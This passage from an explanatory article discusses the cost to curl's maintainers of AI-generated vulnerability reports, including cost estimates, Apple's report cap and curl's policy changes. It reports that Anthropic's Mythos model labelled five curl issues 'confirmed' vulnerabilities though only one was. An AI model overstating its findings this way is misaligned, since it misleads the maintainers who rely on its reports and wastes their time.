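Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security's estimate of what this imbalance costs. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce each finding and $36 to review it, a ratio of roughly 1 to 400. Contrast Security sells security software, and the 30 minutes looks like an assumption rather than a measurement. The estimate also covers both true and false findings.

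Stenberg himself says each report takes hours to days to handle. In May 2026, he and his colleagues spent several hours on a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl produced by Anthropic's Mythos model. They agreed that one was a vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

False reports also increase the time maintainers spend finding each real vulnerability. Suppose every report takes three hours to assess. If 15% of reports describe a real vulnerability, maintainers spend 20 hours on reports for each one they find. If fabricated reports lower that share to 5%, they spend 60 hours.

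Accurate reports have not made curl's maintainers less busy. Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess, and many more of them now arrive. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* describes the relief they felt within days. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly so that others can help assess them. But the work now leads to repairs, since 41 of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scan identified real problems.

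Measures against false reports can also block true ones. Apple limited how many open reports each researcher could have, regardless of whether the reports were true. The Italian company Bynario reached the limit quickly because it had used a ChatGPT model to find more than 50 potential vulnerabilities in three weeks. According to Leong, the limit stopped Bynario from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.
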